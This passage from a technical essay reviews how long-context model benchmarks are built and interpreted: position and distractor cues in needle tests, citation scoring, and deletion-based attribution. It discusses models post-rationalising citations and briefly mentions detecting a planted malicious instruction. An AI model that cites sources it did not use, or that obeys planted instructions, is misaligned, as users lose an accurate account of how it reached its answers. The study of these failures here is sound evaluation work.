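It is tempting to conclude that the model can't read the middle of a long text. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced the maths problems with Wikipedia and news articles of the same length, MiMo-v2-Flash did two points better in the middle than at the end. The position hurt this model only when there were other problems that it could solve by mistake. (Qwen2.5-7B lost 30 points even among the articles, so some models do have trouble with the middle itself.)

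The errors fit this explanation. When the target problem was in the middle of a 64,000-token context, 98% of MiMo-v2-Flash's wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. Across the first five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the share was 76% with the target in the middle and 22% with it at the end. They attribute most of the matches at the end to small whole numbers coinciding by chance. The models seem to have used the final position to identify which problem to solve.

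Repeating the problem in the middle also helped. In texts of 8,000 tokens filled with unanswered problems, placing a second copy next to the first raised accuracy from 22% to 70% for MiMo-v2-Flash and from 40% to 92% for Kimi k2.5. The second copy gives the model another chance to read the problem, but it also marks the problem as special without moving it to the end. When the second copy went at the end, all nine models scored within four points of their usual accuracy for problems in that position. Zhang and colleagues treat this only as a consistency check, because the extra copy changes several things at once.

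Newer models do better on some of these texts. Among worked solutions at 64,000 tokens, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 stayed within four points of their accuracy at the end, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points. Among unanswered problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the length. A careful human reader might also solve the wrong problem unless the instructions make it clear which one counts. Each condition had only 50 problems, so the margin of error is up to 14 points and the smaller differences mean little.

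This experiment moves the whole task, whereas a needle test moves only the needle and leaves the question at the end. In a closer test in NoLiMa, Modarressi and colleagues placed the needle at fixed distances within the last 2,000 tokens and varied how much text came before. With two-step questions, accuracy hardly depended on where in those 2,000 tokens the needle was, but it fell as the total length grew. Position could not explain the fall, because the distance between needle and question had not changed.

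In a needle test, the needle's position gives it away only if the position is predictable, so placing the needle at random or testing it at depths across the whole context removes this cue.

### A needle without rivals

Most haystacks contain nothing else that looks like an answer. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *THE FIRST DROP OF INK*, measured the effect of including passages that do. They mixed the passage containing the answer with distractors, kept the total length fixed, and varied the proportion of hard distractors, which are Wikipedia passages that a search program retrieves for the question but that don't contain the answer. The rest of the text was either repetitive filler like the passkey test's or random Wikipedia passages. The questions came from four existing datasets, with 200 for each setting.

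Accuracy usually fell fastest when the first hard distractors were added. For Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset at 128,000 tokens, raising the share of hard distractors from 0 to 10% caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy. If every hard distractor lowered accuracy equally, that step would have caused 10% of the loss.

Gao and colleagues explain this from the way attention weights add up to one. If p is the proportion of hard distractors, the share of attention that goes to the answer passage is

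α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the total attention that the distractors would receive if they were all easy, b is the total if they were all hard, and c is the attention on the rest of the prompt, each measured as a multiple of the attention on the answer passage. Gao and colleagues estimated that in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, a token in a hard distractor receives about 340 times as much attention as one in the easy filler. If a is 1, b is 340 and c is negligible, the answer passage gets 50% of the attention with no hard distractors, 2.8% when a tenth of them are hard and 0.3% when all of them are.

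On these numbers, about 95% of the loss of attention comes in the first step. Measured accuracy fell less abruptly, so it doesn't simply follow the share of attention. The plateau after the first step may also occur because accuracy can't fall much below its level without the context, however many distractors there are. That level is probably well above zero, since the four datasets ask about real people and places. This would make the first step look larger as a share of the total loss.

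Removing distractors also shortens the text, so Gao and colleagues separated the two effects. In one series, they started with 131,000 tokens, 80% of them in hard distractors, and removed hard distractors until 27,000 tokens remained. In the other, they started with 20% hard distractors and the rest random passages, and removed the random passages. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series as the text shrank to 47,000 tokens. The results diverged at 27,000 tokens, when the first series had almost no hard distractors left and the second consisted almost entirely of them.

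In a third experiment they shortened the text while keeping the proportion of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the text got shorter, by similar amounts at all three proportions. Length mattered even when the amount of competing text was about the same. Models did better on a text of 27,000 tokens with 80% hard distractors than on one of 131,000 tokens with 20%, although both contain between 20,000 and 27,000 tokens of hard distractors.

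In *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) conclude that the main bottleneck is telling similar documents apart, not length alone. Their benchmark, EverMemBench-S, has 483 questions and a collection of documents totalling 326 million tokens. Its distractors closely resemble the evidence but don't support the answer, such as a document about the right subject but the wrong year. To find them, they retrieved the documents most similar to each question's evidence and had a language model check each one. If a document contradicted the answer, they dropped the question. If it also supported the answer, they added it to the evidence, and otherwise they kept it as a distractor. This check matters for any haystack that contains similar documents, because a model could take the correct answer from an undetected second source and appear to have retrieved it from the needle.

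The steep declines were in search programs, not in language models that read the whole text. BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question, placed all the required documents in its top ten for 36% of the multi-document questions when the collection had 64,000 tokens, and for 3% when it had 326 million. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares meanings, fell from 80% to 30%. The best long-context model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, read the whole collection up to a million tokens, and its answer score fell only from 3.55 to 3.28 on a five-point scale.

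These results don't show whether length or similarity matters more, because the larger collections are longer and also contain more near misses. Lin and colleagues also give no scores for the same questions in an ordinary haystack. Gao and colleagues vary one factor while holding the other fixed, and their results suggest that both matter.

### Auditing a haystack for cues

A tester can look for cues before running any language model by checking whether a much simpler program can find the needle. *Leaving the Barn Door Open* (2024) applied this idea to existing benchmarks, using simple classifiers to predict the answers from surface features.

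1. Split each haystack into sentences and label the needle.
2. Describe each sentence by features that require no understanding, such as its length, its position, whether it contains a name or a digit, and how rare its words are in the rest of the text.
3. Train a simple classifier on some of the items, and count how often it ranks the needle first in the others.
4. Repeat this with one more feature, the number of words that the sentence shares with the question.

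The needles in the third step need to vary in wording across items, or the classifier may just learn a stock phrase such as RULER's "special magic numbers". In the archive item, random guessing finds the needle once in 1,000 tries, so even a modest success rate would reveal a cue. The passkey test needs no classifier, because a program that returns the first number in the filler is always right.

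The audit also gives a rough value for s, the rate at which the model succeeds without using the intended pathway. If the classifier finds the needle in 40% of items and the model scores 95%, the formula from the first section gives an r of about 92%. This estimate of r may be too high, since a language model can pick up subtler cues than a classifier with five features.

A classifier's success shows that a cue is available, but the model may not use it. A simple next step is to compare the model's accuracy on items where the classifier succeeds with its accuracy on items where the classifier fails. If the model does equally well on both, that cue probably isn't responsible for its score.

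### Does a lower score show reliance on the cue?

When accuracy falls after a cue is removed, the model may have relied on the cue, or the new task may be harder. NoLiMa's base scores rule out the possibility that the associations were too hard for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 97.3% in short texts without shared words. At 32,000 tokens, it scored 42 points lower on one-step questions than on direct questions, and 73 points lower on two-step questions. Removing the shared words therefore lowered accuracy far more in a long text than in a short one.

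This still doesn't show what the model does when the shared words are present. It may match words and ignore the meaning, or it may use both, with one alone not being enough in a long text. A test can tell these apart only if the shared words point to a wrong answer.

Suppose the question is "Who keeps the archive key?" and the needle now reads "Mara is responsible for unlocking the records room". The tester adds one of two distractors to the haystack. The first, "Tomas drew the archive key on a poster", shares words with the question. The second, "Tomas drew the old lighthouse on a poster", doesn't. Both versions have the same length, needle and rival name. If the model answers "Tomas" more often in the first version, the shared words caused the difference. If the task were merely harder, the model would give wrong answers in both versions and wouldn't favour "Tomas" in the first.

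The same design works for other cues, as long as the two versions differ only in the cue. For position, the tester can move the distractor to where the needle usually appears. The tester also needs to count wrong answers by type, as Zhang and colleagues did, because overall accuracy can't distinguish a model that follows the cue from one that fails for other reasons.

When a needle looks out of place, an even simpler control is to plant several equally conspicuous sentences on different subjects and ask about one of them. With four such sentences, a model that only looks for planted text is right a quarter of the time. If a model scores 95%, r is about 93%, provided no other cue separates the four. The tester can also ask about each sentence in turn, leaving the text unchanged, and check whether the answer changes with the question.

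A model that relies on shared words would pass this last test, and for many uses that reliance is fine. Someone who searches a contract for "termination fee" wants the clause containing those words, and a high score on a test with shared words is relevant evidence that the model will find it. The score is poor evidence that the model will find the clause when someone asks what it costs to leave the contract early. Modarressi and colleagues expect this difference to matter in search systems, where the document with the answer may share fewer words with the question than the irrelevant documents retrieved with it.

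## Do citations and written explanations show which passage was used?

A tester can also ask the model where it found its answer. Several benchmarks number the sentences or passages of the text and require the model to cite the ones that support what it writes. If the needle in the archive item is sentence 412, the ideal reply is "Mara keeps the archive key [412]".

If a model cites sentence 412, anyone can read that sentence to check whether the citation is correct, meaning that the sentence supports the answer. Reading it doesn't show whether the citation is faithful, meaning that the model used the sentence to reach its answer, because the model may have chosen the answer before finding a sentence to cite. Citation benchmarks mostly measure correctness.

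### How benchmarks score citations

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *L-CiteEval*, split long texts into numbered passages and asked 11 models to follow each statement with the passages that supported it. The benchmark has 11 tasks, including a needle test, and its texts run to 48,000 tokens. A small language model that judges whether one text implies another marks the citations, which gives two scores:

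citation recall = statements that their cited passages support / all statements

citation precision = relevant citations / all citations

The cited passages support a statement if together they imply it. When they do, a citation counts as relevant if its passage implies the statement on its own, or if the other cited passages don't imply it. If the passages together don't imply the statement, none of its citations counts as relevant. The overall score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

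Suppose the model writes "Mara keeps the archive key [412][67]", and sentence 67 describes the weather. The two cited sentences together imply the statement, so recall is 1. Only sentence 412 is relevant, because sentence 67 implies nothing about the key and sentence 412 is enough without it. Precision is therefore 1/2 and F1 is 0.67.

These rules apply the ideas of necessity and sufficiency to the relation between two texts. They don't require removing a sentence and running the tested model again, so a citation can get a perfect score even if the model never used the passage.

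LongBench-Cite, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues introduced in *LongCite* (2024), is more lenient. It has 1,000 questions in English and Chinese, with GPT-4o as the judge. A statement gets half a point for recall if its citations support it only partly, and a citation counts as relevant if it supports at least part of the statement. A statement without citations gets a full point if it only introduces, links or sums up other statements, and otherwise gets nothing. The benchmark also reports the average length of the cited snippets, since a model could otherwise score well by citing the whole text.

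Citation scores can depend heavily on the scoring rules. If a statement combines two facts and the model cites the passage for only one of them, L-CiteEval gives an F1 of 0, while LongBench-Cite gives an F1 of 0.67 (recall 0.5, precision 1).

Under both sets of rules, a wrong answer can get a perfect citation score. For example, a model asked who keeps the archive key might reply "Tomas keeps the boiler key [88]". The citation is correct if sentence 88 supports that statement. Both benchmarks therefore score the answer separately.

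### Right answers with wrong citations

On L-CiteEval's needle test, models with nearly the same answer scores had very different citation scores. The answer score measures how many words the reply shares with the reference answer.

| Model | Answer score | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-57B | 91.3 | 15.4 |
| GLM-4-9B | 90.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 76.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.3 | 66.0 |
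| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.2 | 46.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | 87.9 | 11.5 |
| o1-mini | 55.0 | 26.3 |

Tang and colleagues conclude from gaps like these that open-weight models tend to answer from what they already know instead of from the text, but this is hard to believe for the needle test. A model can't know an arbitrary planted sentence unless it memorised this particular test, and Qwen2-57B had the best answer score of all 11 models. Qwen2-57B also cited 1.17 passages per answer on average, so it wasn't leaving citations out. It probably read the needle and then gave the wrong passage number.

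Reading a passage and citing it by number are separate skills. Zhang and colleagues found that on LongBench-Cite, open-weight models often failed to follow the prescribed citation format and also failed to find evidence for some statements. A low citation score is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the text.

Citations can get worse as texts get longer, even when answers don't. Tang and colleagues asked the same questions about texts padded to different lengths. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, GPT-4o's citation F1 fell from 62 in texts under 8,000 tokens to 33 in texts of 16,000 to 32,000, while its answer score went from 63 to 65. GPT-4o may have relied more on memory in the longer texts, since the books and films are public. Or it may have kept finding the right passages but cited the wrong passage numbers. A no-context baseline at each length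 would help distinguish these explanations.

Citation quality also didn't follow question difficulty, which Tang and colleagues ranked by how well GPT-4o answered the questions. On the easiest NarrativeQA questions, GPT-4o had an answer score of 100 and a citation F1 of 41. On the hardest, it had an answer score of 19 and a citation F1 of 55. This can happen because the metric checks the citations against the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

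Asking for citations can also change the answers. All seven existing models that Zhang and colleagues tested were less accurate on average when they had to cite. Claude 3 Sonnet's score fell only from 78.3 to 77.6, but GPT-4o's fell from 78.2 to 69.4. The effect varied by task, and on HotpotQA Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose from 75.3 to 81.3. Testers therefore can't assume that a model answers ordinary questions the same way it does when it has to cite.

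### Matching the listed evidence

A benchmark can also compare the citations with a list of the lines that contain the evidence. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) number every line of the text and ask the model for its answer and "all lines the answer is based on". They compute three scores: the share of replies that answer correctly, the share that cite every listed line, and a joint score for replies that do both. They also compare the answers with those from a prompt that doesn't ask for citations.

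This scoring doesn't penalize extra citations, so a model that cited every line would always get full marks for evidence. The scoring can also be too strict, because it rejects good evidence that isn't on the list. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' tests, on questions about scientific papers, about 44% of the citations pointed to titles or abstracts. An abstract may well paraphrase the answer, but the list contained only paragraphs from the body. Banerjee and colleagues then changed the prompt to forbid citing titles or abstracts.

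The easiest test hides two related facts among thousands of unrelated ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length up to a million characters, with or without citations. A harder test adapts NoLiMa, whose questions share few words with the hidden text that answers them. These are the numbers of correct answers to two-step questions, out of 16 at each length (in characters).

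| Model and prompt | 10,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, answer only | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5, with citations | 14 | 14 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| Sonnet 4.5, answer only | 14 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 8 | – |
| Sonnet 4.5, with citations | 16 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 8 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash, answer only | 11 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with citations | 11 | 15 | 15 | 16 | 14 | 15 |

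Most of these differences come from a few questions. Gemini 3 Flash is the clearest case, because the citation prompt didn't lower its score at any of the 15 lengths tested. The prompt requires line numbers before the answer, so the model has to identify a location first. That may help in the same way as the added sentence that raised Claude 2.1's needle score.

The answer-only prompt also allows "strong, logical inferences", while the citation prompt tells the model to use only the text and to answer "NA" if the text isn't enough. One question asks who can't eat brandade, and the needle states only that Stuart is vegan, so the model has to know that brandade contains fish. A model that follows the citation prompt strictly could reasonably answer "NA", which may explain some of the cases where asking for citations lowered the score.

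When there was only one line to cite (the needle), the strongest models usually cited it. At a million characters, GPT-5 answered 14 of the 16 two-step questions correctly and cited the needle for 13 of those 14, giving it a joint score of 81%. Gemini 3 Flash cited the needle for all 15 of its correct answers.

The results were very different for questions that draw on two to four facts from separate news articles. Banerjee and colleagues gave the models every article containing the evidence, plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in total. In this test the two prompts differed by only one sentence. Asking for citations raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 68% to 82% and GPT-5's from 82% to 86%, and lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 80% to 78%. The joint scores were only 8%, 28% and 28%, respectively. With 50 questions per model, the scores imply the following counts.

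| Result | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all evidence cited | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| Right answer, some evidence missing | 29 | 37 | 25 |
| Wrong answer, all evidence cited | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Wrong answer, some evidence missing | 3 | 8 | 5 |

Across the three models, 74% of the replies with complete citations were correct, compared with 85% of the others. We would expect the opposite if complete citations showed that the model had found the evidence. The samples are small and the types of question differ, so the difference may mean nothing, but there is no sign that complete citations go with correct answers.

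When a model answers correctly but gives incomplete citations, it may have used all the facts and listed only some of them. It may also have found the same fact in another article, or the question may not need every fact on the list. Because the articles describe real events, the model may have already known part of the answer. Banerjee and colleagues call such replies a grounding failure, but only some of these explanations fit that label.

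The table also helps to separate failing to find the evidence from failing to use it. Only 11 of the 150 replies cited all the evidence and still gave the wrong answer. However, Banerjee and colleagues cite *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du and others, 2025), which found that accuracy fell as the text grew, even when retrieval was perfect. A model that cites the right line could therefore still be more likely to answer wrongly in a long text than in a short one.

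Some weaker models struggled to answer and cite at the same time. On 200 of the news questions, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 75% to 54% when it had to cite, and its joint score was 2%. GLM-5.2 kept its accuracy at about 88% and had a joint score of 30%.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested the models on passages chosen by a search program, but those joint scores are hard to interpret. GPT-5's joint score was 34% with the four best passages and 28% with the full articles, yet the four passages contained all the evidence for only 14% of the questions. The scoring seems to require only the listed lines that the search program found, so a reply can pass even when some of the evidence was missing from the passages.

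The "retrieval" in the paper's title refers to this search program. The three models answered 44% to 60% of the questions correctly when given the program's ten best passages, compared with 78% to 86% when given the full articles. The program had to search 609 articles, while the full-article condition guaranteed that the right ones were present. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unequal.

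### Can an incomplete citation be faithful?

In another version of the NoLiMa test, Banerjee and colleagues added a second needle that stated the missing fact, such as that brandade is made with salted cod. Sonnet 4.5 cited the first needle in 65% of cases and the second in 21%. Gemini 3 Flash cited both almost every time.

Sonnet 4.5 scored much lower, but it may have known what brandade is without reading the second needle. If so, not citing that needle was faithful, and a model that cited it without needing it would have scored higher for a less faithful reply.

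Another version makes this explanation easier to check by having the second needle contradict common knowledge, for example by saying that falafel contains minced lamb. A model that relies on memory should think that a vegan can eat falafel, so it needs the second needle to conclude that Stuart can't. If models had skipped the second needle only because they already knew the fact, they should have cited it more often in this version, but on average they cited it 4.6 percentage points less often.

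This is some evidence that the omissions aren't just faithful reports of using memory. It isn't conclusive, because if Stuart is the only character whose diet the text mentions, a model can name him without using any information about what falafel contains.

In Banerjee and colleagues' tests, contradictions lowered average answer accuracy from 76.2% to 69.2% and the average joint score from 49.9% to 44.0%. The gap between the two therefore shrank slightly, from 26.3 points to 25.2, although the paper reports that contradictions widen it. Contradictions also didn't make right answers noticeably more likely to come with incomplete citations.

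### Citations added after the fact

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite. In the paper's example, the question is what the capital of Germany is. One document says that the capital is Berlin, and another says that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that answers from memory might cite the first document, and this citation would be correct but unfaithful because the model didn't use the document to reach its answer. It might also cite the second document because it contains the word "Berlin".

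Under one definition, a citation is faithful if the cited document was in the text the model received, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. This definition leads to two tests. Altering the relevant information in the document should change either the statement or how the model arrives at it. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations, as long as the answer stays the same.

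Their four-step experiment applies the second test to Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents and cite them.

1. The model answers a question from the Natural Questions dataset, using five passages of about 100 tokens each, and cites its sources.
2. Wallat and colleagues take a short statement from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a document that the model hadn't cited for it.
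3. The model answers the question again with the altered document among its sources.
4. If the new answer contains the same statement, they check whether the model now cites the altered document for it.

The experiment is based on the assumption that a bare phrase at the end of a document is no reason to cite it, so a model that cites the document must be matching words to an answer it already has. The model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of cases. When it did, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that was a random document, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

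A planted phrase in one kind of document misled the model 57% of the time. Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but the experiment can't measure what share of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

The planted phrase may also have influenced the answer. If a passage describes a very large penguin and ends with the words "Emperor penguin", a reader could take the phrase as the bird's name. The model would then have a reason to cite the passage, and the citation might even be faithful. The low rate for random documents fits this explanation, because a model that only matched words would have cited them about as often. (The comparison isn't perfect, since the random documents were added to the five passages while the others replaced their originals.)

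A model that cites the altered document may also have given a faithful citation. It can cite several documents for the same statement, so it may have kept its original citation and added the new one. Cohere's prompt template may make such additions more likely, because the model writes its answer first without citations and then again with them.

Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that checking this would require looking at the model's internal states. They also call for tests on more models. They tested only one, a 2024 model compressed to fit on one graphics processor, and it read only about 500 tokens at a time. Their experiment suggests that post-rationalisation probably happens, but it doesn't show how common it is, especially in long texts.

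### Training models to cite

Citation scores can rise sharply without any training for faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues built a training set of 44,600 long texts with questions and cited answers. A language model wrote a question and an answer for each text. A search program then used the answer to find matching passages, and the model cited those passages and narrowed the citations to sentences within them. Zhang and colleagues discarded examples with too few citations.

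The model therefore wrote the answer before the search for citations began, and the citations show only which passages best matched the finished answer. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design because they don't reflect how the model produced the answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on these examples. It reached a citation F1 of 72.0 on LongBench-Cite, against 19.7 for Meta's own instruction-tuned version and 65.6 for GPT-4o. The trained model writes its answer and citations together, so it may well use the passages it cites, but nothing in the training examples rewards it for doing so. The 52-point difference from Meta's version shows that a model can learn to find supporting sentences, which helps anyone checking an answer, but it doesn't show that the citations became more faithful.

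Tang and colleagues offer more direct evidence that citations reflect what a model reads. They recorded which positions received the most attention while Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B wrote citations for multi-document questions. The number of correct citations correlated with the number of correct passages that the attention heads picked out, with coefficients above 0.7. They conclude that citations can be used to verify whether a model is answering from the text.

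The measurement records where the model attends when it writes the citation, which is too late to support that conclusion. A model that has guessed "Mara" also has to attend to sentence 412 to find its number. A better test would measure attention while the model writes the answer, and compare answers the model could give without the text with answers it could only get from the text.

### Written explanations

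A written explanation can include steps that a line number leaves out. In the brandade example, a model might write that Stuart is vegan, that brandade contains fish, and that Stuart therefore can't eat it. The explanation shows that one of the facts came from outside the text, which citing the needle alone wouldn't show.

Explanations written before the answer can also affect it. When Banerjee and colleagues asked for up to three sentences of reasoning instead of citations, every model's accuracy on two-step questions rose, by 27 points on average. But this change also removed the required output format and the instruction to use only the text. When they added the reasoning but kept the citations and format, every model still improved, by 12 points on average. This suggests that the models use what they write. It doesn't show that the explanation is complete or accurate, because it could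 help by recalling a fact about brandade even if it misdescribes how the model found Stuart.

According to research that Wallat and colleagues review, models rely heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and merely produce it after the fact in others. An explanation that proved faithful for arithmetic may therefore not be faithful for retrieval.

In a needle test, citations and explanations also don't show whether the model used the question to find the sentence it cites. A model that picks the only name in the haystack can still cite sentence 412 and explain that "the text says Mara keeps the archive key". The explanation is true and the citation is correct. The citation is even faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, because the sentence supports the answer and caused the model to give it.

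A more specific explanation would be easier to test. If the explanation is that the model chose sentence 412 because that sentence is about the archive key, the tester can check this by changing the question or the text and running the model again.

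## Does the answer change when the passage is removed or altered?

A direct way to test whether a passage produced an answer is to change the text and run the model again. Deleting the needle (the passage that contains the answer) tests whether it was necessary, and deleting everything else tests whether it was sufficient. The tester can also change the needle's content, for example from "Mara" to "Jonas", and check whether the answer changes too.

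### Deleting, isolating and swapping the needle

The swap is the most specific test because a model that relied on the needle should then answer "Jonas", which it would be very unlikely to do by accident. After a deletion, such a model should stop answering "Mara", but a model that the edit disrupted in some other way might stop too. The swap also preserves the text's length, the needle's position and nearly all its wording. If the model still answers "Mara" after the swap, the name must have come from somewhere else, such as a second passage.

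The new name shouldn't occur anywhere else in the haystack. Trying several names also helps, because a model may be more likely to write some names than others.

Isolating the needle changes the task much more, since it shrinks a 20,000-token text to 20 tokens. If the model answers correctly from the needle alone, the needle contains enough information and the model can use it, but this doesn't show that the model found the needle in the full text.

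Swaps are harder to interpret when the needle states a well-known fact, because a model that still gives the original answer may have processed the altered needle but answered from what it learned in training. LastingBench's rewritten evidence has the same problem.

### Removing, replacing and duplicating retrieved passages

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, made similar changes to passages that a search program had picked for a model, five per question. The model gave an answer, its confidence and a list of the passages it had used. Jain and Vedam then chose one passage, preferably one that the model had listed and that came from an article the dataset marks as supporting the answer. They removed it, replaced it with a passage that doesn't support the answer, or added a second copy.

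Besides correctness, they measured three things. Grounding is the share of the listed passages that come from the supporting articles. Confidence error is the gap between the model's confidence and 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. Trace divergence combines several changes in the reply:

D = 0.5 · J + 0.3 · A + 0.2 · |c − c′|

J is the share of passages listed in either run that appear in only one list, A is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't, and c and c′ are the confidence ratings before and after. These are the results for Qwen-3 8B on 200 HotpotQA questions.

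| Condition | Correct | Grounding | Confidence error | Trace divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Passage removed | 28.5% | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Passage replaced | 27.0% | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Passage duplicated | 58.5% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The model got 22% right in a separate test with no passages, so removing one well-chosen passage out of five eliminated most of the benefit of providing passages. Replacing the passage lowered accuracy about as much as removing it, which suggests that the loss came from the missing information, not from the shorter text. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on 100 questions. It got 69% right with the original passages, 48% after removal, 49% after replacement and 67% after duplication.

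Some of the loss may come from the prompt's instruction to use only the passages. When Jain and Vedam removed the article on Brown County, Kansas, the model answered a question about the county's population with "Unknown". The instruction could have produced that reply even if the model had learned the figure in training.

Some of the trace divergence after a removal follows from how it is calculated. If the model listed two passages and one is removed, J is at least 0.5 and D at least 0.25, even if the answer and the confidence stay the same. The small divergence after duplication is more interesting because correctness didn't change. Jain and Vedam conclude that a second copy is redundant for the answer but still changes the model's behaviour. However, D can't be negative, so random variation between runs would also produce a positive average. Comparing two runs of the unchanged prompt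 would show how much of the 0.07 is noise.

Jain and Vedam also tested whether passages interact. On 51 questions where the program had found two supporting passages, removing the first lowered the answer's F1 by 0.205, removing the second by 0.186, and removing both by 0.493.

The averages exaggerate the interaction between the passages. If the first passage is essential for half of the questions and the second for the other half, each single removal does half as much damage on average as removing both, even though the passages don't interact on any question. Comparing the removals within each question avoids this problem, and there removing both passages lowered F1 by only 0.046 more than removing the more important one.

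About seven of the 51 questions showed a clear interaction, in which removing either passage alone did no harm but removing both did. This suggests that the model needed only one of the two passages, although Jain and Vedam call such passages complementary and describe them as jointly necessary. If a question needed both, removing either one would be enough to break the answer, and removing the other as well would do no further harm.

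### Scoring every passage

The tester may not know which passage to remove from an ordinary document. Context attribution scores every passage by its influence on the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this contributive attribution in *ContextCite*. Corroborative attribution instead identifies passages that support the answer, as a citation score does.

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes each passage in turn and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. For a text C, a question Q and an answer R, the score of passage s is

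LOO(s) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without s, Q)

If the model gives "Mara" a probability of 0.95 with the needle and 0.02 without it, the needle scores ln(0.95 / 0.02), or about 3.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The model computes the probability of its original answer without writing a new one, which takes a single forward pass (one run of the text through the model).

The archive text has 1,000 sentences, so leave-one-out needs 1,001 passes. A text ten times as long needs about ten times as many passes, and each pass processes ten times as much text, so the total work grows at least a hundredfold.

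Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduce this work in several ways.

- Caching: everything before the deleted sentence is unchanged, so the model can reuse the keys and values it has already computed. This should halve the work, and in practice it made the method about 1.6 times as fast.
- Hierarchy: the program first deletes whole paragraphs, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. If the archive text has 100 paragraphs and the program keeps two, it needs about 100 long passes and 20 very short ones.
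- Proxy models: a smaller model from the same family computes how probable the large model's answer is. On HotpotQA, the scores from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from one with 70 billion. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.88.
- Pruning: the small model discards the passages with the lowest scores, and the large model scores the rest.

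Combining these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. Liu and colleagues judged accuracy by whether the shortcuts found the same top passages as exact leave-one-out, so the shortcuts share any faults of that method. Using a small model as a proxy for a large one can also credit a passage that the large model didn't need, because the large model may answer from memory where the small one has to read the text.

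### Deleting half the text at random

Instead of deleting one sentence at a time, ContextCite deletes many at once and works out afterwards which deletions mattered.

1. It creates a random version of the text by keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. It computes the probability p of the original answer given this version, and converts it to a logit, y = ln(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, but logits have no limits, which suits a linear model better.
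3. It repeats this for, say, 32 random versions.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the logit from the sentences present:

ŷ = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v_j is 1 if the version contains sentence j and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight w_j is that sentence's attribution score. ContextCite finds the weights by minimising the sum of squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). This technique, called LASSO, pushes most weights to zero.

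Thirty-two measurements can be enough to estimate 1,000 weights if only a few sentences matter, because the number of measurements required grows roughly with k log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total number of sentences. In the archive example, about 16 of the 32 versions contain the needle, and "Mara" is probable only in those. Another sentence is very unlikely to be present in exactly the same versions.

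Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on texts with a planted malicious instruction that controlled the model's response. ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time. This test is useful because the tester knows the true cause, but an instruction that controls the whole response is probably easier to detect than an ordinary fact.

In long-context tests, random deletion leaves the model with about half of the original text and about half of the distractors, so the scores measure performance on an easier search than the benchmark's. Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. If "Charlie lives in New York" is deleted from a story, the "he" in the next sentence may seem to refer to somebody else.

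### Learning from attention and searching by halves

ContextCite needs a new set of random versions for every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this by predicting the effect of a deletion from the model's attention weights. Their method, AT2, gives passage s the score

score(s) = Σ_h θ_h · A_h(s)

where A_h(s) is the attention from head h to the passage while the model writes the answer, and θ_h says how far to rely on that head. To learn the values of θ, they made 32 random deletions in each of 2,000 training examples and chose the values that best predicted the results.

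Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as running ContextCite on 2,000 answers. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one forward pass. In tests on summaries and question answering, AT2 was about as accurate as a method that made many deletions for each answer. Averaging the attention of all heads was much less reliable. AT2 only predicts the effect of a deletion, so a tester who needs firm evidence about a particular answer still needs to delete the top passage and check whether the answer changes.

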